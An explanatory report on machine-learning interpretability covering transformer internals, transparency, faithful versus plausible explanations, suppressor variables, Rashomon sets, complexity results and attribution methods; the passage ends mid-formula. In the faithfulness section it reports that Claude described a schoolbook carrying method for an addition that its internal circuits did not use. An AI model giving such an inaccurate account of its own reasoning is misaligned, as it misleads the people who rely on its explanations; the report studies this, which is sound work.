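# Interpreting large transformers and simpler models: methods and limits

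## What it means to interpret a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how a trained model gets from its input to its output. The models range from formulas simple enough to work by hand to the neural networks behind chatbots. A bank may want to know why a credit model turned an applicant down, and a hospital may want to know what a risk score depends on before its doctors rely on it. Developers of language models want to know whether a correct answer came from a method that will keep working on new questions. The term "interpretability" has no agreed definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas.

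### Two models a person can read

In this report, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers to make the function's outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the numbers stay fixed, and using the model means applying the function to a new input.

Take a linear regression that estimates systolic blood pressure from age, body mass index (BMI) and daily salt intake in grams, with invented figures:

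pressure = 80 + 0.5 × age + 0.8 × BMI + 1.0 × salt

For a 60-year-old with a BMI of 25 who eats 10 grams of salt a day, the formula gives 80 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 140. It has four parameters, and the usual training method, least squares, picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors on the examples.

A decision tree handles the same task with yes-or-no questions. In a three-level tree, the first question might be "is age above 55?" The answer determines the second question, which might be about BMI or salt, and a third question leads to one of eight leaves, each with a predicted pressure. The tree has seven questions, each made up of a variable and a threshold, so with the eight leaf values the whole model consists of 22 numbers.

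### Inside a transformer

A large language model is also a function with fixed numbers in it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, and their basic task is to predict the next piece of a text from what came before.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the code numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each code. In the 32B model of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully open family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, each vector has 5,120 entries.

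From here on each token position carries a running vector, for which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, prefer the name residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. If h stands for the stream before a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The K2-Horizon 32B model has 64 layers, so the final vector at a position is the original token vector plus 128 additions.

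Attention moves information between positions. Each layer of the 32B model has 64 attention heads. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. To score each token up to and including the current one, the head multiplies the current token's query by that token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may at first carry traces of both sports and animals. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the animal part can drop out.

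The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its hidden units, or neurons, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, and uses the result to scale a fixed vector that is added back to the stream. In K2-Horizon's variant, each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies the nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the two together. Before the nonlinear step, a neuron is much like a linear regression with 5,120 coefficients. Each layer has 26,624 neurons, and the whole model has about 1.7 million.

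After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for each of the 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The model has 34.8 billion parameters. Based on its published dimensions, about 26.2 billion are in the MLP layers, 6.0 billion in attention and 2.6 billion in the two matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Other open models are far larger. Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi's model card lists 104 billion as active for any one token. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and uses learned weights to choose among the blocks' summaries, whereas a standard transformer keeps a running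 total.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton separated three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. Its training procedure is algorithmically transparent if people understand how the procedure arrives at the parameters and what it guarantees.

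A person can easily simulate the small regression and the small tree, but simulating the transformer is impractical. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 2,000 years to produce the probabilities for a single token. Much of the difficulty comes from the transformer's size, and models considered simple also become hard to simulate when they are large.

| Model | Numbers fixed by training | Work for one prediction |
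|---|---|---|
| Regression, 3 variables | 4 | 3 multiplications, 3 additions |
| Tree, 3 levels | up to 22 | 3 comparisons |
| Regression, 10,000 variables | 10,001 | 10,000 multiplications, 10,000 additions |
| Forest of 500 trees, 10 levels each | up to about 1.5 million | 5,000 comparisons, then an average |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 34.8 billion | about 67 billion multiplications and additions per token |

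At ten seconds a term, the regression with 10,000 coefficients would take a person 28 hours to work through, and nobody could hold it in mind afterwards. The forest, which averages the predictions of its 500 trees, is no better. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a big enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Belle and Papantonis make the same point about rules in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020). Each rule may be simple, but nobody can work through a very large number of them mentally. For trees, the answer also depends on whether one wants to simulate a single prediction or the whole model. A tree with 20 levels can hold about a million questions, but any one prediction uses only 20 of them, so a person can check a single decision in a minute or two without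 grasping the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models designed to be readable, caps the depth of its standard trees so that a person can simulate them.

Lipton conceded that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thought human capacity so limited that disagreement about it could span only several orders of magnitude. The regression and the 32B transformer differ in size by almost ten orders of magnitude.

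A model can be decomposable without being small. In the blood pressure formula, 0.5 means that the prediction rises by half a unit for each extra year of age if the other two inputs stay the same, although the value of such a coefficient can depend heavily on which other variables are in the model. A tree's questions can be read as plain text. Coefficients and questions are only understandable in this way if the inputs are meaningful. *Interpretability in ML* trains a three-level tree to recognise digits from the 784 grey values of an image. The tree gets half of them right, and anyone can follow its three comparisons, but it is not at all clear why those pixels and thresholds should separate one digit from another.

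Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which converts each token to a vector and then converts that vector directly into next-token scores. Multiplying its two matrices together gives a table with one entry for every ordered pair of tokens. Each entry has a plain meaning, such as how much "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". With K2-Horizon's vocabulary, the table would have 63 billion entries. Adding the layers back removes these plain meanings. Training doesn't label neurons, and individual neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

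Least squares provably finds the one best set of coefficients, provided no input is an exact combination of the others. The common way to grow a decision tree is to choose the best question at each step. This is easy to follow but may not produce the best tree overall, though some newer algorithms do guarantee a minimal one. Transformers learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the prediction error. Each adjustment is simple calculus, but Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood why such methods work as well as they do or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Developers can now forecast part of the outcome. For example, four K2-Horizon models of very different sizes followed nearly the same error curve once the team had normalised it. Developers still cannot forecast the mechanism a model will learn. Barez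 and colleagues write that people specify the learning process but not what the model learns from it.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* use "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the steps from input to output can be inspected, which is a weaker requirement than Lipton's. An open transformer meets the weaker requirement, because every multiplication is visible, but not Lipton's.

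### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

When a model is too large to read, people rely on explanations of it, which can be wrong without their noticing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it. Because the judge takes the reason to be the model's own, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst thing the judge could get.

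An explanation of a small model is easy to check. If someone attributes the prediction of 140 to the patient's smoking, the explanation is false because smoking does not appear in the formula, even if a doctor finds it plausible. An explanation of a transformer cannot be checked at a glance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's own model, Claude. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers traced the internal activity and found two parallel paths, one that approximated the sum and one that worked out the last digit. By Anthropic's own account, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artifacts, so the two-path account is probably incomplete and could miss some carrying. Even so, Claude's explanation matches the textbook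 method much better than it matches anything the researchers found inside the model.

People's ratings of an explanation do not show whether it accurately describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that raters who understood the model would not need the explanation, so ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also make its users more successful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

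Matching outputs is a better test, but an explanation can pass it and still misdescribe the computation. Suppose a program computes (x − y)(x + y) and someone explains it as squaring both numbers and subtracting the second square from the first. The explanation gives the right output for every input, yet the program never squares anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and reserve explanatory faithfulness for explanations whose intermediate steps match the model's. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, so they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness. Six years later, that is still hard to do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness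 an open validation problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

### The model and the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin notes that machine learning researchers use "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, which is separate from how the world works.

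An accurate description of a model can suggest a false conclusion about the world, as in a medical case that Lipton retells. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. This reflected a real pattern in the hospital records, but it would have been wrong to infer that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The asthma patients had survived more often because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it might have withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

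People can also mistake a fact about the world for a fact about the model. Smoking is bad for the heart, but the blood pressure formula doesn't use it. Facts about the model and facts about the world are even easier to confuse with language models, because their inputs and outputs are statements about the world. Evidence that a network represents "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true would be evidence only about the network.

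### Full access without understanding

Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Publishing a model removes the secrecy. The K2-Horizon team, for example, released the final weights of all six of its models, along with 380 checkpoints (copies saved during training and at its end), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs and the code. Anyone with the hardware can run one of these models on a sentence, record every number it computes, change one of them and run it again.

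Interpretability researchers have better experimental access to their subject than most scientists do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that they can make exact measurements, repeat experiments perfectly and intervene at any point, yet understanding "remains elusive". Keller and Eisenmann similarly write that the hardware and the matrix multiplications are well understood but the purpose of the individual parameters is not. Anthropic, which has complete access to its own models, wrote in 2025 that it did not understand how they do most of what they do.

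Elhage and colleagues compare interpreting a transformer to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which has all its instructions and runs correctly but lacks the names and comments that explained them. The comparison is inexact because no one wrote source code for what a transformer learns, so researchers have no original to check a reconstruction against. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the variables that matter in the computation are generally neither parameters nor neurons. Researchers have to guess at them and then look for evidence, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

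## What simple models reveal and where they mislead

The variables in a simple model are usually its inputs, which have names such as age or salt. A reader doesn't have to guess what each variable represents, as they would with a transformer, and can go straight to the number beside its name. Those numbers describe the model exactly, but people often take them to mean more than they do.

### How to read four kinds of model

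A reader takes a linear regression one coefficient at a time, as with the blood pressure formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, fitted this formula to apartment sales on the Upper West Side of New York:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model predicts a price of $840,000 for a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet. The bathroom coefficient is 350 times the floor area coefficient, but only because one is in dollars per bathroom and the other in dollars per square foot. The researchers' ten practice examples ranged from 540 to 1,990 square feet and had one or two bathrooms, so floor area could change the prediction by $1.45 million and bathrooms by only $350,000. Logistic regression, the usual variant for yes-or-no outcomes, works the same way except that the sum is the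 logarithm of the odds. If a feature's coefficient is 0.7, increasing that feature by one unit roughly doubles the odds.

In a decision tree, the answers on the way to a leaf form a rule, such as "if someone is over 55 and eats more than 8 grams of salt a day, predict 150". Leo Breiman (2001), who gave trees an A+ for interpretability, once grew a large one to predict how long criminal cases in Colorado took from arraignment to sentencing. One of its questions separated out District N, where delays were longer. After he showed the tree to a group of judges, he heard one tell another that he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet. The judge was right that the tree linked District N to longer delays, but it didn't show why they were longer. The question means only that knowing the district improved the prediction at that point in the tree, which could also happen if District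 N had more complicated cases.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one whose condition is met determines the prediction. For example, a hypothetical list for pneumonia assigns high risk if oxygen is low; otherwise, high risk if age is over 80; otherwise, medium risk if the patient has cancer; and otherwise, low risk. The third rule covers only cancer patients who have normal oxygen and are 80 or younger, though it could be misread as covering all cancer patients. Readers have to keep more exceptions in mind for rules further down the list.

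A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the sum of a regression but replaces each straight line with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome and g is a fixed function, for instance the log-odds when the outcome is a probability. The reader gets a graph for each variable instead of a coefficient. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia model whose age graph sits at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and reaches about 0.35 from age 85. On the log-odds scale, this difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by 1.8. The model also has ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, which are shown as heat maps and adjust the effect of age for some patients.

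### The asthma pattern

The false lesson about asthma and pneumonia came to light in a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.) A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers concluded that the networks had surely learned the same thing, and decided against using them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but worried that they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned to recommend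 outpatient treatment for them.

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables, and trained a GAM with pair terms. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on this problem. The asthma graph again showed lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive treatment. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule system of the 1990s had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, though the team believes that the neural network had learned those patterns too. If so, the rules would have been an incomplete guide to the network. People can see a readable model's own patterns, but they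 can only guess from them what another model has learned from the same data.

Anyone can edit the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk. The right value must come from medical knowledge, because the records contain little about asthmatics who went without intensive care. Deleting the term only treats asthmatics as average. Retraining without the asthma variable might not work either, since a correlated variable such as wheezing could take over part of the pattern.

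Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial purposes. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, and asthmatics die less often. But a hospital deciding whom to treat needs to know what would happen without that care.

Some of the graphs also reflect how the hospital recorded its data. The heart rate graph is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the data contain no heart rates in that range, so the flat line is not evidence that these rates are equally safe. The heart rate of 91% of patients appears as 0, apparently because staff did not think normal values were worth recording.

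### A large weight on an irrelevant variable

The asthma term reflected a real association in the records. A linear model can also put a large weight on a variable that has no association with the outcome whatsoever. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a minimal example. Let s be a brain signal and n a disturbance such as the heartbeat, independent of s. One sensor picks up both and another picks up only the disturbance:

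x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

y = s

The task is to predict y = s from two sensors, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where n is a disturbance. The exact model is y = x₁ − x₂, and least squares will find it. The second sensor gets a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the first one's, although its covariance with y is Cov(n, s) = 0 and it predicts y no better than guessing when used alone. Its weight cancels the disturbance in the first sensor. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. For example, when s = 3 and n = 5, the sensors read 8 and 5, and the model returns 3. If s and n vary equally around zero, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone is half its value, here 4, and it accounts for only half of the variance in y.

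The weight on the second sensor can be arbitrarily large. In the general version in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, the two sensors may record the disturbance at different strengths. If the second records it at a tenth of the strength, x₂ = 0.1n, its weight has to be −10. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues constructed a two-class case in which the first channel alone correlates with the class label at 0.83 and the second at 0.04, which is no more than chance. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

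The weight of −1 correctly describes the function, because changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed moves the output by the opposite amount. But when the heartbeat gets stronger, both sensor readings rise together and the output doesn't change. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that cases like this make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a variable. If a hiring model has a non-zero weight on sex, the weight alone doesn't show whether the model is favouring one sex or removing a sex-related difference from some other score.

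The 2013 paper's remedy is to compute an activation pattern, which is the covariance of each input with the model's output. In the example, Cov(x₁, s) equals the variance of s and Cov(x₂, s) is 0, so the pattern correctly locates the signal in the first sensor, which is what a surgeon looking for its source needs to know. An engineer who wants to know what the model computes still needs the weights, because a model built from the pattern would predict y = x₁ and leave the heartbeat in.

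Other kinds of simple model have the same problem. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that GAMs also give weight to suppressors, and that a sparse model may keep a suppressor among its few variables. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data were generated. This holds for conclusions about the world, but a reader can still work out from the formula what the model does with a given input.

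### Correlated inputs and unstable trees

In the sensor example, the data determine the weights exactly, but they barely determine the weights when two inputs carry nearly the same information, which is called collinearity. Suppose a clinic's blood pressure formula has relied on a food diary to measure salt, and the clinic adds a urine test for salt that almost always agrees with the diary. The formula will make nearly the same predictions with 1.0 × diary, 1.0 × test, or half of each. It will also make nearly the same predictions with 5 × diary − 4 × test, where the negative weight looks like evidence that salt in the urine lowers blood pressure.

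For two inputs with correlation r, the variance of the first coefficient is

Var(b₁) = σ² / (N × Var(x₁) × (1 − r²))

where σ² is the variance of the errors and N the number of examples. A correlation of 0.9 makes the coefficient's standard error 2.3 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated inputs, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it 7 times as large. More data shrinks this uncertainty, whereas no amount of data would change the suppressor's −1.

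Correlated inputs can also produce coefficients with signs that look wrong. The second version of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment model, which used eight variables, had a negative weight on the total number of rooms. Apartments with more rooms generally have higher prices, but this weight describes the effect of an extra room when floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms stay the same. In that case, an extra room may just mean smaller rooms.

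Trees are unstable for a related reason. Breiman found that after removing a random 2–3% of the data he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on test data. If "is age above 55?" is only slightly better than "is BMI above 27?" as the first question, removing a few patients may reverse their order. The tree then splits the patients into different groups, and every later question depends on those groups. A reader who took the first question to be the most important fact about blood pressure would then reach a different conclusion because of a few missing records.

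### Equally accurate models that disagree

Breiman saw instability as a symptom of a more general fact, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. With 30 variables there are 142,506 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of these regressions may have an error within 1% of the best. Breiman gave three such equations as an illustration. They use 14 variables in total, and only one variable appears in more than one equation.

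Researchers now call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set. For a class of models F, such as all trees up to a certain size, with f* the best of them and ε a small tolerance,

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

For some model classes, a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents TreeFARMS, an algorithm guaranteed to find every small tree in the set. Other methods of generating varied trees mostly returned duplicates or trees too inaccurate to belong. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin attributes large sets to noise in the outcome. Where chance plays a big part, as in criminal reoffending, many models reach the same limit on accuracy. She expects a weaker effect where the input determines the answer, as when a picture either contains a chair or does not.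 She also argues that a large set is likely to contain a simple model.

When a Rashomon set, the set of near-best models, is large, an analyst can choose a model that gives the explanation they want. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this explanation hackability and measures it by counting how many of these models rank a given variable among their most important. If only a minority do, the analyst can choose whether to present that variable as important without losing accuracy. Analysts can also influence the explanation unintentionally. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), equally accurate models of gene expression point to different genes, and the range of settings the analyst tries affects which genes are reported.

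One response is to measure a variable's importance across the whole set of good models. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) reviews methods that give a range or a distribution instead of a single figure. Importance in every good model is stronger evidence that a variable matters than importance in one published model. But a suppressor can also look important throughout the set, as x₂ would in the sensor example, where every near-best linear model gives it a weight close to −1.

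The reading of a particular model can still be correct. If a bank uses one of Breiman's three equations to decide on loans, that equation's coefficients determine the decision. But because there are two others, the bank could have chosen another equation, and the one it uses is weak evidence about what makes people repay. Whether one trained network can have several valid explanations is a separate question.

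### Do readable models help their readers?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their apartment models to test whether people benefit from seeing inside a model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, all laypeople. In the first, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices. One group worked without a model. The others saw either the two-variable or the eight-variable regression, with the coefficients either visible or hidden. These groups saw the same apartments and, after rounding, practically the same predictions, so differences between them came from how the model was presented. After ten practice examples, they guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

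People who saw the two-variable model with its coefficients were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box followed theirs (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped them, since on average it was more accurate than they were.

The results were worse when the model made a mistake. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives about $1.5 million because each bathroom adds $350,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this inflated figure less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national median, gave the same result.

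In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People with visible coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown. Information overload fits these results well, though the experiments did not measure attention directly.

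The study covers one kind of model and one task, and experts who work with a model every day might do better. The researchers themselves did better, since they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and design the three-bathroom apartment accordingly. Visible coefficients helped people who were looking for failures, even though they hindered those who were busy estimating prices.

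### How hard it is to compute an explanation

The experiments measured what people get out of a readable model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, left people out and asked how much work a computer needs to answer questions about a model's decisions. They considered models that take n yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. Suppose a bank approves a loan if

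3 × steady income + 2 × home owner + savings + existing customer ≥ 4

and an applicant has a steady income and a home but neither of the other two, for a score of 5. Barceló and colleagues studied four queries:

- *Minimum change required*: can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? Here one change is enough, because without the home the score is 3.
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: is there a set of at most k of the applicant's inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the others are? Income and home together do. Neither does alone.
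- *Check sufficient reason*: does a given set of inputs guarantee the decision?
- *Count completions*: with some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? With a steady income, seven of the eight do.

The comparison covers three classes of model. A perceptron is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the bank's formula. A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can merge again and which tests each input at most once on any path. The third class is multilayer perceptrons, which resemble the MLP layers of a transformer but stand alone.

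| Query | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The same is true of counterexamples for coNP-complete problems. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder, because even checking a proposed solution can require solving an NP-type problem. #P-complete problems require counting the solutions.

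The smallest change to the inputs that reverses a perceptron's decision is easy to find. We rank the inputs by how much each supports the decision, then flip them one at a time, starting with the strongest, until the decision changes. No such ranking works for a network, because a network can implement any logical circuit. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as NOT, and one that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) acts as AND. Questions about networks therefore include the computationally hard questions about logical formulas.

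The table supports the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to explain than networks, except that counting completions is #P-complete for perceptrons too. For perceptrons, the difficulty comes from weights with many digits, and a fast method can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for networks. Linear models and trees can't be ranked overall against each other. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary tree. The path to a leaf is always a sufficient reason, but it may be longer than necessary. For example, if a tree splits first on age and then predicts high blood pressure for heavy salt eaters on both branches, their path includes age even though it doesn't affect the prediction.

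Later work supports the ranking for another query: how much of an input can change without changing the decision. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds this easier to answer for perceptrons and decision diagrams than for neural networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) complicates the ranking by restricting explanations to realistic inputs. If a neural network determines which inputs are realistic, explaining even a simple model can become as hard as explaining a network.

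These worst-case results imply that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can quickly find the smallest change for every network, but finding it may still be easy for a particular trained network. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible input combinations, and a computer can try them all. With 784 inputs there are about 10²³⁶ combinations, so an algorithm has to exploit some regularity in the network. Training may well produce such regularities, but the theorems do not address that. Barceló and colleagues suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice. They took a step in this direction by studying depth, and showed under a further unproven assumption that finding the smallest change is harder for a certain kind of network with 36 layers than with 6.

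Polynomial time also doesn't make a model readable. A computer can easily answer most of these queries for a perceptron with 10,000 inputs, but no person can take in a model that large. Running time is also measured relative to the model's size, and the same function can be small in one form and huge in another. To decide whether an odd number of 30 inputs are "yes", a tree needs more than a billion leaves, while a network needs only about 30 hidden neurons. An algorithm that is fast relative to the tree's size is no help in that case. All four queries also concern only how the output depends on the input, so even complete answers would not reveal the steps by which a network computes the output.

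## Attribution: which inputs mattered

People often want to know which parts of the input led to a model's output. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether income or savings counted for more, and a lawyer may ask which sentence of a contract a language model's answer is based on. An attribution gives each input a number representing its share of the credit for a particular output.

### Exact shares in a linear model

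In a linear model, the shares follow directly from the weights once we choose a baseline, which is another input to compare with. If x is the actual input and x′ the baseline,

contribution of input i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

and the contributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′). The blood pressure formula predicts 140 for the 60-year-old with a BMI of 25 who eats 10 grams of salt a day. For a 40-year-old with the same BMI who eats 5 grams, it predicts 125. Compared with that person, age contributes 0.5 × 20 = 10, salt contributes 1.0 × 5 = 5 and BMI contributes nothing, for a total of 15. If the baseline is an 80-year-old instead, age contributes −10. Both figures for age are correct, because they explain the difference from two different people.

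These contributions describe the function, so a suppressor such as the heartbeat sensor gets credit too. With a baseline of zero, its reading of 5 contributes −5 to the estimate of the brain signal. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning it orders every pair. If the food diary matters more in one good blood pressure formula and the urine test matters more in another, a single ranking for both must either be wrong about one formula or rank the two inputs equally.

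### Inputs that work together

The linear formula works because an extra gram of salt adds the same amount to the prediction whatever the patient's age. It fails when inputs interact. Suppose one model computes x₁ OR x₂, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and another computes x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 only if both are. Both models return 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so for each model there is one unit of credit to divide between the two inputs.

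We could set each input back to 0 in turn and record how far the output falls. For OR, the output stays at 1 each time, so both inputs score 0. For AND, the output falls to 0 each time, so both inputs score 1 and their scores add up to 2.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up to the right total. To compute them, we start from the baseline, switch the inputs on one at a time, credit each with the change it causes, and average over all possible orders. With OR, the first input switched on gets the full credit of 1, and with AND the second one does. Each input therefore scores 0.5 in both models. These scores add up to 1, but they no longer distinguish a model in which either input is enough from one that needs both.

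Both patterns occur in text. If a prompt states a deadline twice, deleting only one mention may leave the answer unchanged, as with OR. In "not bad", the two words are favourable only together, as with AND. The OR pattern also occurs inside networks, where backup components can hide the effect of removing another component.

### Four ways to score the words in a prompt

For a language model, f might be the log-probability of the answer it gave, and the inputs are the words or tokens of the prompt. (Researchers can use similar calculations to divide credit among a network's internal parts.)

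A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, it equals the input's weight. In K2-Horizon's 32B model, each token is a vector of 5,120 numbers and so has 5,120 gradients. Researchers often combine these into one score by multiplying each gradient by the matching entry of the vector and adding up the products. Plain gradients need no baseline, but they describe only tiny changes. For example, a smooth version of OR, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, has the gradients 1 − x₂ and 1 − x₁. Both are 0 at (1, 1), even though changing both inputs to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

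Integrated gradients (IG), which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At the point (α, α), the gradient is 1 − α for the smooth OR and α for the smooth AND, x₁x₂, and both average 0.5. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral within 5%. IG scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that IG is unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), that within a certain class of methods only IG satisfies completeness and three other axioms. The proof doesn't determine which baseline to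 use. For images, people often use a black picture. For text, they may use vectors of zeros or padding tokens, but the points between such a baseline and a real sentence generally don't correspond to any text.

The general formula for Shapley values is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

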